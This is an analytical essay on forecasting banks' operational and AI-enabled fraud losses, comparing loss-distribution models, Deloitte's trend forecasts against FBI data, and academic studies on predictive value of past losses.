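The Federal Reserve's stress test estimates how much capital large banks would lose in a severe recession lasting nine quarters. Its operational risk model is a loss distribution approach with the least stable part removed. For each of the seven event types, the Fed divides every past loss of at least $20,000 by the bank's assets and treats the top 1% of these ratios, across all banks, as the tail.

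The number of tail losses follows the usual Poisson distribution. Its rate is the average of the bank's own record and a share of the industry's that depends on the bank's size. To set the size of each loss, the model draws a ratio of loss to assets at random from the pool of real tail losses and multiplies it by the bank's current assets. A $50 million fraud at a bank with $250 billion in assets becomes a $100 million fraud at a bank twice as large. The Fed runs 250,000 simulations and adds the average cost of ordinary losses to each. It uses gross losses because banks recover less in bad times.

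The Fed takes the 93rd percentile of the simulated totals, roughly a 1-in-15 event. It chose this level because four severe recessions occurred in the 60 years to 2015. That makes sense for a recession test, but the frequency of recessions has no particular connection with fraud.

Drawing from a fixed pool of real losses keeps the results stable, but the Fed acknowledges that it also limits the range of outcomes. No single simulated fraud can be larger, relative to the bank's assets, than the largest one on record. The model would also respond slowly if AI made large frauds more common. If a bank had one tail fraud a year for 19 years and two in the 20th, its average rate would rise by only 5%, to 1.05 a year, even though the number had doubled in the last year. An increase in fraud would also be hard to see in the total, because external fraud made up 4.9% of the operational losses that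 these banks incurred from 2000 to 2022, compared with 72.5% for failures of duty to customers and flawed products.

Until 2025 the Fed averaged this model's result with that of a regression, which predicted operational losses from unemployment, house prices and other economic measures. In October 2025 it proposed dropping the regression, because the link between losses and the economy was strong around the 2008 crisis but weaker in other downturns. The change was not made in time for the 2026 test. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) says that test would generally use the 2025 models, and it does not list operational risk among the exceptions. The Fed left capital buffers unchanged regardless of the results, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026).

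On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes intended to make the stress test more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed will seek public comment on its scenarios and models every year and average the test results over two years. Averaging makes a bank's capital requirement steadier but does not improve the estimate of its losses.

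A decade after the Basel Committee proposed to end the AMA, the United States had still not formally done so in its ordinary capital rules. The largest US banks calculate operational risk under the "advanced approaches" rules, which historically relied on AMA models, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*. US regulators proposed to replace these rules on 19 March 2026. The main proposal would cover the largest, most internationally active banks and those with significant trading, according to the Federal Reserve staff memo *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (2026). Other banks could choose to adopt the new approach, which includes a requirement for operational risk, the Federal Reserve said in a fact sheet (2026).

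Under the proposal, operational risk-weighted assets would be 12.5 times the business indicator component, according to Holland & Knight (2026). National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* explains that a bank holding capital equal to 8% of those assets would hold exactly the amount of the component. The formula has no multiplier based on the bank's past losses, so a bank that lost ten times as much to deepfake fraud as a rival of the same size would face much the same requirement, apart from any effect of the losses on the accounting figures used to calculate the indicator.

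The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation is one of the agencies behind the proposal, but its chair, Travis Hill, said he was sceptical that regulators could measure operational risk accurately with "a complex, standardized formula", American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* reported. The agencies set 18 June 2026 as the deadline for comments on a companion proposal for other banks, according to the Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2026).

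### Which failures matter for AI-enabled losses

A bank that forecasts AI-enabled fraud for its own budget avoids several of the AMA's problems. Its forecast doesn't have to be comparable with other banks', and a low forecast doesn't reduce its capital requirement. The bank can lower the forecast when it has evidence that a new control works. It also doesn't have to estimate losses rarer than once in ten years.

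Fraud losses come to light faster than the legal losses did. The Arup transfers took a week, and fraud victims usually find out in months rather than years. Long delays could return where the parties dispute who must pay, for example if customers sued their banks over payments they made after deepfake calls.

Models of AI-enabled losses would be just as unstable. The instability comes from having few large losses and a heavy tail, and the record of AI-enabled losses is shorter than the records that proved inadequate for the AMA. Modelling these losses separately would also add to the parameters that Cohen complained about. If a bank with 15 cells split one of them, external fraud, into AI-enabled and other losses, it would need at least two more severity parameters and 15 more correlations, with at most a few years of labelled data to estimate them.

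Using other banks' loss data would also cause problems again. A bank that has never suffered a large deepfake fraud has to learn from banks that have. If it already forbids staff to approve payments based on a video call, it should give less weight to frauds that this rule would have stopped. But an anonymous record of "external fraud, €4 million" doesn't show whether the rule would have stopped that fraud. ORX's new AI flag would narrow the search, but it wouldn't show how each fraud was carried out.

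The implications of the legal losses are less clear. They show that a whole class of loss can grow far beyond its history within a few years, and AI-enabled fraud could do the same. Sands and colleagues made a similar prediction about cyber attacks in 2016, writing that a model based on past losses would almost certainly underestimate future ones. The public record for the following years doesn't clearly support them. Cyber losses made up 1% of their $468 billion in losses, or about $5 billion, which is roughly $0.5 billion a year if most of it dates from 2008 to 2016. Financial firms reported about $0.6 billion a year from 2020 to early 2024, according to the IMF figures given earlier. This comparison is rough because the two collections differ, and cyber losses are so heavy-tailed that a few quiet years are weak evidence. Still, if a bank had tripled its cyber forecast in 2016 in response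 to the warning, the forecast would probably have been too high for most of the next eight years.

Fines on one bank did tend to precede fines on others in the same market, which gave one early sign of the legal losses. For AI-enabled fraud, the nearest equivalent would be a count of attempted attacks on other banks. Loss databases mostly leave these attempts out because a failed attack costs the bank less than €20,000.

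## Do simple trend forecasts perform better?

A simple trend forecasts the total yearly losses of a large population, such as everyone who files a complaint with the FBI, about as well as any other available method. A frequency and severity model has to include a trend to do as well. Trends don't help predict rare extreme losses, and they can't isolate the losses that AI caused, although news stories have quoted the best-known trend forecast, Deloitte's, as if it counted only those losses.

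### How Deloitte reached $40 billion

Deloitte's forecast, published in May 2024, gave each of the FBI's 26 crime types an AI risk score and assumed three growth rates per type, for conservative, base and aggressive adoption of generative AI by criminals. Deloitte says it relied on past trends and its staff's judgement, but its article doesn't list the scores or the rates, so nobody outside the firm can rerun the forecast with different assumptions.

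The often-quoted $40 billion is the aggressive scenario. Biometric Update's *Deloitte predicts losses of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud* gives a conservative figure of about $22 billion, The Daily Hodl (2024) gives a base case of $30 billion, and Deloitte writes that fraud could cost "as much as" $40 billion. Starting from $12.3 billion in 2023, these totals imply growth of about 16%, 25% and 34% a year. Deloitte states a rate of 32%, which would bring losses to only $37.3 billion. Rounding doesn't explain this $2.7 billion gap, but it is much smaller than the $18 billion difference between the lowest and highest scenarios.

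The forecast's starting figure of $12.3 billion shows that it covers all reported internet crime. The FBI's 26 crime types for 2023 add up to $12.35 billion, and they include ransomware, threats of violence and crimes against children. The Daily Hodl described the forecast as fraud "from generative AI" rising from $12.3 billion, which would mean that all the losses reported to the FBI in 2023 went to criminals using generative AI.

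The scenarios give a rough estimate of AI's effect because they differ in how far criminals adopt it. Projected losses for 2027 are $8 billion higher with base adoption than with conservative adoption, and another $10 billion higher with aggressive adoption. But Deloitte's staff chose the growth rates that produce these differences, and there is no scenario in which criminals don't use AI at all, so the differences can't be used to calculate how much loss AI adds.

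### The forecast after two years

Losses reported to the FBI were $4.2 billion in 2020, $6.9 billion in 2021, $10.3 billion in 2022, $12.5 billion in 2023, $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.877 billion in 2025. At Deloitte's stated growth rate of 32% a year, the 2025 figure would have been $21.4 billion, less than 3% above the FBI's total. That is a good result for a forecast made with data up to 2023.

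Deloitte started from the sum of losses across crime types, which is slightly below the FBI's headline total. The fairest comparison is therefore with the same sum for 2025, $20.3 billion. By that measure, the forecast was about 6% too high, a slightly larger error than the headline total gives.

A forecaster at the end of 2023 could also have ignored AI and continued the FBI's totals in one of several simple ways. A straight line through the 2020 and 2023 figures rises by $2.77 billion a year. The growth rate of the latest year, 2023, was 21%. The average growth rate from 2020 to 2023 was 44%. Here is how each would have done, alongside Deloitte's scenarios with steady growth:

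| Forecast | Forecast for 2025 | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from 2023 | $12.5bn | $20.9bn | −40% |
| Deloitte, conservative | $16.4bn | $20.3bn | −19% |
| Straight line | $18.0bn | $20.9bn | −14% |
| Latest growth rate | $18.4bn | $20.9bn | −12% |
| Deloitte, base | $19.2bn | $20.3bn | −5% |
| Deloitte, stated 32% | $21.4bn | $20.3bn | +6% |
| Deloitte, aggressive | $22.2bn | $20.3bn | +9% |
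| Constant growth since 2020 | $25.9bn | $20.9bn | +24% |

Deloitte's base and aggressive scenarios were both more accurate than every simple baseline, so its staff's judgement may have added something. I would not put much weight on this. The average of the three trend baselines, $20.8 billion, is within 1% of the outcome and closer than any of Deloitte's figures, but nobody had a reason to choose that average in advance. When several forecasts fall on both sides of an outcome, some combination of them will nearly always be close to it.

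### A good total with the wrong parts

The match on the total would support Deloitte's account of AI if the growth had come from the types of fraud that Deloitte expected AI to increase. Deloitte published a separate figure for only one type, business email compromise, which it singled out as especially vulnerable. In its aggressive scenario, these losses would reach about $11.5 billion by 2027, which implies $5.8 billion in 2025 if they grow at a steady rate from 2023. Actual losses in 2025 were $3.05 billion.

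| Crime type | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $4.57bn | $8.65bn | +89% |
| Business email compromise | $2.95bn | $3.05bn | +3% |
| Tech and customer support scams | $0.92bn | $2.13bn | +131% |
| Personal data breach | $0.74bn | $1.31bn | +77% |
| Government impersonation | $0.39bn | $0.80bn | +102% |
| Employment scams | $0.07bn | $0.36bn | +417% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $0.02bn | $0.22bn | About 11 times higher |
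| All types | $12.35bn | $20.30bn | +64% |

Losses from business email compromise fell 6% in 2024 and rose 10% in 2025. They would have to nearly double in each of the next two years to reach the $11.5 billion that Deloitte forecast for 2027 in its aggressive scenario. That forecast hasn't failed yet, but losses are far below the path it implied. Investment fraud and tech support scams supplied two-thirds of the growth in total losses. If Deloitte's aggressive scenario was much too high for email fraud but still close on the total, it must have been too low for other types of fraud.

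AI may well have helped the investment scams, but the FBI tagged only $893 million of the 2025 losses as AI-related. Even if every tagged dollar was an added loss, that is about a ninth of the increase since 2023. The tag misses a lot, so Deloitte could still be right about AI. The totals can't confirm this, because cheaper cryptocurrency transfers, larger scam compounds in Southeast Asia or victims' greater willingness to report could have produced the same increase.

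The phishing figures look most like the effect of better AI-written lures. Complaints fell by 36% between 2023 and 2025 while losses rose about elevenfold, so the average loss per complaint rose from $63 to about $1,130. But a change in how the FBI's analysts classify complaints could produce the same pattern, and phishing accounts for only 2.5% of the growth in total losses.

Losses grew 57% a year from 2020 to 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. This timing gives little support to AI as an explanation for the growth, and the earlier surge shows that losses can grow very fast without generative AI. The slowdown isn't evidence that AI is harmless, though, because much of the earlier surge may have come from the pandemic, when more of people's lives moved online.

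Estimates of the loss added by AI depend on which simple trend is used to represent the world without AI. Subtracting the trend from the actual loss in 2025 would give an AI contribution of $2.8 billion with a straight line, $2.5 billion with the latest growth rate, and minus $5 billion with constant growth since 2020, which would mean that AI had reduced fraud. All three baselines use the same four years of data, and there is no strong reason in the data to prefer one.

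### How much two years can prove

The 2024 and 2025 outcomes aren't fully independent tests, because many of the same criminals were using the same methods in both years. A forecast that is too low for 2024 will probably be too low for 2025. Small choices in fitting also change the forecast. Constant growth gives $25.9 billion for 2025 if the curve runs through the 2020 and 2023 figures, and $28.3 billion if it is fitted by least squares to the logarithms of all four years' figures.

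Repeated one-year-ahead forecasts give a few more tests from the same data. Two simple rules are to forecast that losses will grow by the same percentage as in the year before, or by the same number of dollars.

| Year | Reported losses | Growth | Same percentage (error) | Same dollars (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $10.3bn | 49% | $11.3bn (+10%) | $9.6bn (−7%) |
| 2023 | $12.5bn | 21% | $15.4bn (+23%) | $13.7bn (+10%) |
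| 2024 | $16.6bn | 33% | $15.2bn (−9%) | $14.7bn (−11%) |
| 2025 | $20.9bn | 26% | $22.0bn (+6%) | $20.7bn (−1%) |

The same-dollars rule missed by 7% on average, the same-percentage rule by 12%, and a forecast of no change by 24%. Using a growth rule is clearly better than assuming no change for this series, but four forecasts are too few to show that the same-dollars rule is better than the same-percentage rule. No growth rule would have worked for Hong Kong in 2025.

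For 2026, the same-dollars rule gives $25.2 billion. If the error stays within the range of the last four, the FBI's next total will be between about $23 billion and $28 billion. But if the four past errors and the next one all come from the same distribution, the next one has only a 60% chance of falling within that range. A 90% range by this method would require 19 past errors.

Nineteen years of forecast errors would include a period very different from the present. According to the FBI, losses were between $1.0 billion and $1.1 billion in both 2010 and 2015, then roughly quadrupled by 2020. Extending the trend from 2010 to 2015 would have given a forecast of about $1 billion for 2020. The forecaster has to choose between a short record that resembles the present and a long one that doesn't, as does a modeller using an LDA.

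### Forecasts that are harder to check

A later Deloitte forecast covers authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick victims into sending the money themselves. It uses fraud reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 20 of the agency's 48 categories. In the baseline scenario, losses rise from an estimated $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028. They reach $18.2 billion that year if AI-driven fraud outpaces the defences of banks and society.

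These totals imply growth of about 16% and 22% a year. Deloitte estimates that losses to impostor scams grew 27% a year from 2020 to 2024, and that losses to investment scams rose more than fourteenfold over the same period. The baseline therefore assumes a marked slowdown, and relies more on judgement than a simple trend forecast would. That may be wise, since losses can't keep growing fourteenfold every four years for long.

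It will take years to find out, because with steady growth the two scenarios differ by only about $0.5 billion in 2025, and the first year's data can hardly distinguish them. The $8.3 billion is also an estimate, so anyone checking the forecast will have to use the same categories and other assumptions as Deloitte. The forecast's closest thing to an estimate of AI's contribution is the $3.3 billion difference between the scenarios in 2028, which also comes from assumed growth rates.

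Cybersecurity Ventures, a research and publishing firm, forecast that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion a year by 2025, about 500 times the losses reported to the FBI for that year. The firm extrapolated from an unverified estimate of $6 trillion for 2021, assuming growth of 15% a year. The forecast covers much more than stolen money, including lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and damage to reputation. No organisation records the worldwide total of these losses, so the forecast can't be validated, and I don't see any use for it in a bank's model.

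The Consumer Federation of America's scaled-up estimate isn't an independent check on a trend either, because it seems to be a multiple of the FBI total. According to beSpacific, the estimate rose 25.8% in 2025, the same percentage as the FBI total.

### A frequency and severity model needs a trend too

The loss distribution approach (LDA) has no advantage in forecasting the expected total. An LDA fitted in the usual way to the FBI's complaints from 2020 to 2023 would treat all four years as draws from one distribution, so its expected annual total would be the four-year average, $8.5 billion. That is 59% below the 2025 outcome and less accurate than assuming no change from 2023.

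The modeller can repair this by raising the number of losses and their average size to the levels expected in 2025. But the modeller has to choose those growth rates, and the resulting expected total is a trend forecast. If the modeller expects 17% more complaints and a 7% higher average loss, as happened in 2025, the expected total rises by 26%. Raising the total by 26% directly gives the same answer with one assumption instead of two.

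Forecasting the number of complaints and their average loss separately would be worth the extra work if each were steadier than the total loss. They do not appear to be in the FBI's data for complaints with a listed crime type. From 2023 to 2024, the number of these complaints fell 6% and their average loss rose 38%. From 2024 to 2025, the number rose 18% and the average rose only 7%. A modeller who continued the first pattern would have forecast fewer complaints with a much higher average loss for 2025.

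Phishing explains most of the reversal. It makes up a large share of complaints but only about 1% of losses, and phishing complaints fell by about 105,000 in 2024. Without phishing, complaints rose 17% in 2024 and 26% in 2025, while the average loss rose 11% and then stayed flat. Excluding phishing barely changes total losses, but the 2025 growth then comes entirely from more losses rather than partly from larger ones.

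The two methods should be compared mainly on the range they give around the forecast. For the country as a whole, the LDA's range is far too narrow to be of much use. With a million complaints and the σ of 2 from the earlier worked example, chance alone gives the yearly total a standard deviation of about 0.7%, or $150 million. The best simple rule missed by ten times that much on average, so nearly all of the uncertainty is about the trend.

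For a single bank, chance can matter more than the trend. If trend forecasts are typically off by 10%, random variation is as large as that error at about 5,500 losses a year, and larger when there are fewer. A bank with 100 frauds a year, averaging €100,000 each, has an expected total of €10 million and a standard deviation of about €7.4 million. A 26% rise in the expected total adds €2.6 million, which the bank couldn't distinguish from chance in any one year. A trend line through its last five totals would mostly reflect when the largest frauds happened.

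A simulation of frequency and severity shows how much this bank's total losses can vary even when nothing has changed. It can also give an estimate, though an unreliable one, of a once-in-1,000-years loss, which a trend cannot. A sensible forecast would take the expected growth from a trend, preferably one based on a much larger group of banks, and the range from a simulation that also lets the growth rate vary.

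### Do a bank's past losses predict its next ones?

Both methods assume that past losses carry information about future ones. Filippo Curti of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond and Marco Migueis of the Federal Reserve Board tested this in *Predicting Operational Loss Exposure Using Past Losses* (2016). They used confidential loss data that 31 large US banks reported to the Fed, with some records going back to 2000. They asked which summary of a bank's past losses best predicted its total loss in the following year, both on average and at the 95th percentile, the once-in-20-years level.

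The four candidate predictors were the average yearly total, the average number of losses above $100,000, the average size of those losses, and the 95th percentile from a simplified loss distribution approach (LDA). The LDA drew the number of losses from a Poisson distribution and their sizes from the bank's own recorded losses. Each of the four predicted future losses on its own. But large banks lose more than small ones every year, so almost any measure of past losses will look predictive until the test accounts for bank size.

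Once Curti and Migueis controlled for the bank's debt and equity, its supervisory rating and whether the economy was in recession, only the number of past losses still predicted future losses. One more loss above $100,000 a year was associated with about $1.9 million more in expected losses the next year and about $4.6 million more at the 95th percentile. The LDA figure no longer had a statistically significant relationship with either. When they also gave each bank its own baseline, a higher LDA figure was associated with a lower 95th percentile for future losses, the reverse of the expected relationship.

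Curti and Migueis explain that one huge loss raises the average total, the average size and the LDA figure, although a bank rarely suffers two such losses within a short record. It barely changes the number of losses. Their result is the best direct evidence that a simple count can forecast a bank's bad years better than a simulation, but it concerns a basic LDA without a fitted tail, which they note probably underestimates extreme losses. A fitted tail might do better in principle, but it would react even more strongly to one new loss.

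Curti and Migueis found stronger evidence that past losses help predict future ones in a larger follow-up, *The information value of past losses in operational risk*, which analysed 300,549 losses of at least $20,000 at 38 banks from 2000 to 2017. They predicted each quarter's total from the previous four quarters, using logarithms to reduce the influence of very large losses. Bank size and other financial measures explained 68% of the variation. Adding the average past total raised this to 74%, and using the number and average size of past losses separately raised it to 78%.

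Modelling frequency and severity separately improves forecasts, though the gain is modest compared with how much a bank's size already predicts. Frequency was the more important predictor. A 1% higher loss count over the past year went with a 0.85% higher total loss in the next quarter, compared with 0.39% for a 1% higher average loss size. The latest year's count contained nearly all the useful information about frequency. For severity, average loss sizes from two or three years back were more informative, since it takes longer to tell a lasting rise in severity from one bad loss.

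External fraud was among the most predictable types. A 1% higher average total over the past year was associated with 0.79% more external fraud in the next quarter, the strongest link among the seven event types. The average size of past frauds was not significant once the model included their count. Last year's count is therefore a good starting point for a bank forecasting next year's ordinary fraud losses.

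Some of this predictability comes from lasting differences between banks, which are less useful to a bank that wants to know whether its own losses will rise. When Curti and Migueis gave every bank and every quarter its own baseline, the effect of a 1% higher past total dropped from 0.51% to 0.18%. The effect of a higher count only dropped from 0.85% to 0.78%, so a rise in a bank's own count seems to predict higher losses.

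The follow-up also found that measures of past losses predicted the 95th percentile. These included the average total, which had failed in the 2016 tests. The later tests used more data, a shorter memory and a different scale, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but a finding that depends on such choices deserves some caution. Neither study tested the once-in-1,000-years level. Both judged their regressions on the same years used to estimate them, and neither compared the regressions with a trend fitted to each bank's totals.

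Curti and Migueis concluded that capital rules would track risk more closely if they took past losses into account. The formula that US regulators proposed in March 2026 leaves past losses out. Curti and Migueis's most useful finding for forecasting may be that peers' loss counts help predict a bank's losses. Even after accounting for a bank's own record, a 1% higher loss count among its peers, relative to their assets, went with 0.59% higher total losses at that bank in the next quarter. The average size of the peers' losses had no significant effect. The result covers all operational losses, so it may not hold as strongly for fraud alone, but rising fraud counts at its peers still give a bank a reason to raise its forecast before its own count increases.

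## Can the models cope when AI changes the pattern of losses?

Frequency and severity models can follow a gradual change in losses if the modeller gives recent years more weight, but the estimates become noisier. The models can't predict a sudden jump, and a bank with few losses a year may need several quarters to notice one. Adding outside information, such as the type of attack, has so far improved forecasts less than hoped.

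### What has to stay the same

For the loss distribution approach, stationarity means that the yearly rate of losses λ and the severity distribution both stay the same. AI can change both. The rate λ is itself the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed, so:

expected yearly total = attempts × success rate × average loss

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on a bank, 2% succeed and the average loss is €100,000. The expected total is €2 million. Then AI triples the attempts and raises the average loss by 20%, while the bank's own AI detection halves the success rate. The expected total rises to €3.6 million. The loss record shows 30 frauds a year instead of 20, but it doesn't show that attempts have tripled.

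The record can also look stationary when the risk has changed. If attempts quadruple and better detection cuts the success rate to a quarter, a bank that recorded 20 frauds a year will still record 20. But if criminals then find a way round the detection system, it will record 80 a year.

The parameter ξ matters most for rare extreme losses and is the hardest to track. In the earlier example of a bank with ten losses a year above $1 million, a rise in ξ from 0.9 to 1.1 raised the once-in-1,000-years loss fivefold. With ξ held at 0.9, doubling the number of those losses multiplies the once-in-1,000-years loss by 1.9, and doubling their scale β multiplies it by two. The bank would probably notice a doubling in the number of large losses within a year or two, but it couldn't confirm the change in ξ soon enough to be useful.

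### A sudden break in Japan

Japanese companies must report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, publishes monthly counts of leaks through unauthorised access in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). The counts rose slowly from spring and then jumped.

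| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Leaks affecting over 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

A Poisson model fitted to April, May and June predicts about 90 reports for the first 16 days of October, with a standard deviation of 9.5. The actual number was 78 standard deviations higher. Letting the rate vary by 20% from period to period raises the standard deviation only to about 20.

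More responsive methods would have failed too. September's rate gives a forecast of 162 reports, an exponential trend fitted to April through September gives about 160, and repeating the August-to-September growth gives about 215. Spring wasn't a stable baseline either, because its daily rate was already 64% above the previous fiscal year's. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) puts that year's total at 1,256, or 3.4 a day.

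The number of attacks probably rose less than the number of reports. A company and its contractor may both report the same leak, and one attack on a cloud provider can affect many firms. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an extreme case from 13 November, when an attack on one service, Plaid's KARTE, led to data breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October.

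The regulator's table doesn't show which attacks used AI. Nippon.com says only that people think many of them did. The table also leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, which report through other ministries, so it can't show whether attacks on banks rose as sharply.

Severity may also have changed. Among leaks with a reported number of people affected, 3.5% of those in October involved more than a million people, compared with 1.7% from April to September. This comparison is provisional because about a quarter of the October reports did not yet include a number.

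CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap AI models. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. If that is right, AI has mostly raised the frequency of attempts, and banks' losses will depend heavily on their defences.

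Clubic reported the same month that the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 newly recorded software flaws in 2026, over twice the 2025 total, and that attackers had exploited a steady share of about 1.4%. At that rate, the number of exploited flaws rose from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026.

All of these figures are counts, not amounts lost. Reports in Japan ran at about nine times the spring rate, but a bank that multiplied its cyber loss forecast by nine would be assuming that the average loss hadn't changed. If most of the extra incidents were small leaks, losses would rise by much less than ninefold. If attackers used the stolen data for fraud months later, the losses might appear in another category and another year.

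### Shorter memories, trends and alarms

The simplest remedy for drift is to discard old data. Suppose a bank's frauds have grown 20% a year and the true expected number for next year is 20. The bank forecasts that number by averaging its past counts:

| Years averaged | Average forecast | Error due to growth | Typical chance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 10 | 8.4 | 58% too low | ±5% |
| Last 3 | 14.0 | 30% too low | ±11% |
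| Last 1 | 16.7 | 17% too low | ±20% |

The last year alone gives the best forecast here, despite having the largest chance error. If frauds had stayed at 20 a year, the ten-year average would be better, with a chance error of 7% against 22% for the last year alone. The modeller has to choose how many years of data to use before knowing which case applies.

Shortening the window harms estimates of severity far more than estimates of frequency. One year of 20 frauds may include only one or two large ones, too few to estimate the tail. A sensible compromise is to estimate the number of losses from the latest year and the shape of the tail from a much longer record. Curti and Migueis's results on recent counts and older loss sizes support this. But the compromise assumes that AI doesn't change the tail's shape, which the bank can't check.

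Fitting a trend removes the error due to steady growth, but it adds a parameter and a new risk. The choice of trend matters as much here as it did for the FBI's yearly totals, and a break in the trend can ruin the forecast for the following period as well as the one in which it occurs. Daily reports in Japan rose fivefold from September to early October. A modeller who continued the latest growth rate each time would have forecast 215 reports for those 16 days in October and then about 8,000 for November.

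A bank can at least set an alarm for an unusual number of frauds. If it normally has five a quarter, the Poisson distribution gives a 3% chance of ten or more, so an alarm set at ten would go off falsely about once every eight years. If the true rate doubled, the alarm would have a 54% chance of going off in the first quarter and a 79% chance within two quarters. This is slower than in Japan, where the regulator's October count made the change clear within days. Banks that shared fraud counts quickly would detect a change sooner than any of them could alone.

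### Does more detail improve the forecast?

The modeller can also let frequency and severity depend on outside information. For frequency, the usual form is:

ln λ = a + bx

Here x is an explanatory variable, such as the number of phishing attempts. Each extra unit of x multiplies the expected number of losses by e^b. The scale and tail index of the generalised Pareto distribution can depend on variables in the same way.

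Modelling the number of losses as a function of a variable x allows that number to change, but assumes that the link between x and losses stays the same. The forecaster also needs next year's value of x, which may be no easier to predict than the losses.

Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber Risk Taxonomies*, tested whether knowing the type of attack improves forecasts of loss size. They used Advisen's data from 2008 to 2021, which cover 165,545 events but include both a recorded loss and a known type for only about 4,300. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the larger half of the losses in a five-year window and used it to forecast the distribution of the next year's losses. They then moved the window forward a year at a time, which gave nine test years and 1,380 losses to check the forecasts against.

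The basic model used the date, the company's revenue, number of employees, sector and location, and whether the event was linked to others. Malavasi and colleagues added attack types from each of seven classifications in turn. For comparison, they also ran the model once without attack types and once with each loss randomly assigned to one of four meaningless types, because a classification that does no better than random labels adds nothing useful.

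The forecasts were compared using scoring rules, which evaluate a whole forecast distribution rather than a single number. For every possible loss level, the continuous ranked probability score, for example, compares the forecast probability that the loss will be below that level with what happened. A forecaster who put a 90% probability on a loss below $1 million does well at that level if the loss is $300,000 and badly if it is $5 million.

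These results use a score that gives most weight to large losses. A value above 1.64 means the classification did significantly better at the 5% level.

| Classification | Against no types | Against random types |
|---|---|---|
| Advisen's 14 attack types | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Four broad attack types | 2.28 | 4.93 |
| Operational risk categories | 1.55 | 1.60 |
| Types grouped by fit to a Pareto model | 1.54 | 1.74 |
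| Types grouped by fit to a lognormal model | 1.51 | 1.55 |
| Matrix of frequency and severity | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Attack type and importance of the sector | 1.81 | 1.15 |

Only the four broad types (data breach, privacy violation, phishing and skimming, and security incident) beat both comparisons. The operational risk categories, which are closest to how banks classify losses, beat neither. Malavasi and colleagues conclude that insurers should ignore attack types when modelling the size of losses.

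The test is weaker than it looks because many of its results seem to depend on about two extreme losses. When a few losses account for nearly all of the difference between two models, the statistic is close to the square root of the number of those losses. Many of the values are just above 1.41, the square root of two.

The score is also a problem. Cyber losses may have an infinite mean, which makes the ordinary score unusable, so Malavasi and colleagues first converted each loss into its position within the forecast distribution. But if the forecast distribution is far too wide, nearly every loss falls close to its middle, so the converted score doesn't reliably favour the correct distribution.

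In a separate, more telling check, Malavasi and colleagues tested whether the next year's losses were spread across the forecast distribution as they would be if the forecast were accurate. Models using the two classifications at the bottom of the table passed in some years, but all the others failed in every year, whether or not they included attack types. The forecast distributions were usually wrong a year ahead, even though the models used a short window, a time trend and several facts about each company.

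Malavasi and colleagues say that classifications help to forecast the number of events, but their figures only partly support this. The difference from a model without a classification was significant in only four of the nine years (2013, 2014, 2016 and 2017). The results are also almost identical for all seven classifications, which is odd if the test measured how useful each one is.

More data won't soon show which model is better. In a simulation, the equally weighted score never detected the better model, even with 5,000 losses, and Malavasi and colleagues estimate that detecting it reliably would take another 40 to 50 years of data. They call this "an absurdly long period" because cyber risk changes so quickly.

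An "AI-enabled" label would add another category, with fewer labelled losses than most of the types in this test. Until someone shows otherwise, a bank would do better to fit one severity distribution to all its external frauds and use the label, if at all, to track how many are AI-enabled.

### What banks' own AI staff predict

The best evidence that a measure of AI predicts operational losses concerns banks' own use of AI. In *AI and Operational Losses*, McLemore and Mihov (2025) matched confidential loss reports to staff data from 36 large US bank groups, which held about 82% of the industry's assets in late 2018. The sample covers 259,408 losses of at least $20,000 from 2010 to 2018. They measured AI investment as the share of employees whose résumés showed AI skills, which averaged 0.065%.

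McLemore and Mihov compared each group's quarterly losses per dollar of assets with its share of AI staff the year before, controlling for size, growth, profitability, sources of income and other features. An AI share one standard deviation higher was associated with 24% higher losses, or about $12 million a quarter for the median group. The estimates imply about 17% more individual losses and a 13% higher average loss. Very large losses were 22% to 30% more frequent.

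They attribute the link to three types of loss: failures of duty to clients (about 35% of the total effect), external fraud (about 25%) and system failures (1%). Most of the rest comes from internal fraud and processing errors, but those estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The median group lost about $3 million more a quarter to external fraud alone.

A link like this doesn't show that AI caused the losses. Banks with high losses might hire AI staff to reduce them, or lax management might cause both the hiring and the losses. McLemore and Mihov therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects a bank's AI staffing but should have no other connection with its losses. They chose the share of a bank's science and technology staff in 2010 who had graduated from universities that were already strong in AI research. Banks tend to keep recruiting from the same universities,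 so those with ties to these universities could hire AI specialists more easily once demand rose sharply.

The method first predicts each bank's AI share from its 2010 ties, then relates losses only to the predicted part, which can't be a response to later losses. The coefficient rose from 6.4 to 12.8, implying 49% higher losses for each standard deviation increase in AI share. The coefficient stayed between 9.6 and 17.2 after McLemore and Mihov controlled for ties to strong computer science departments, local labour markets, region and the banks' losses from 2000 to 2009.

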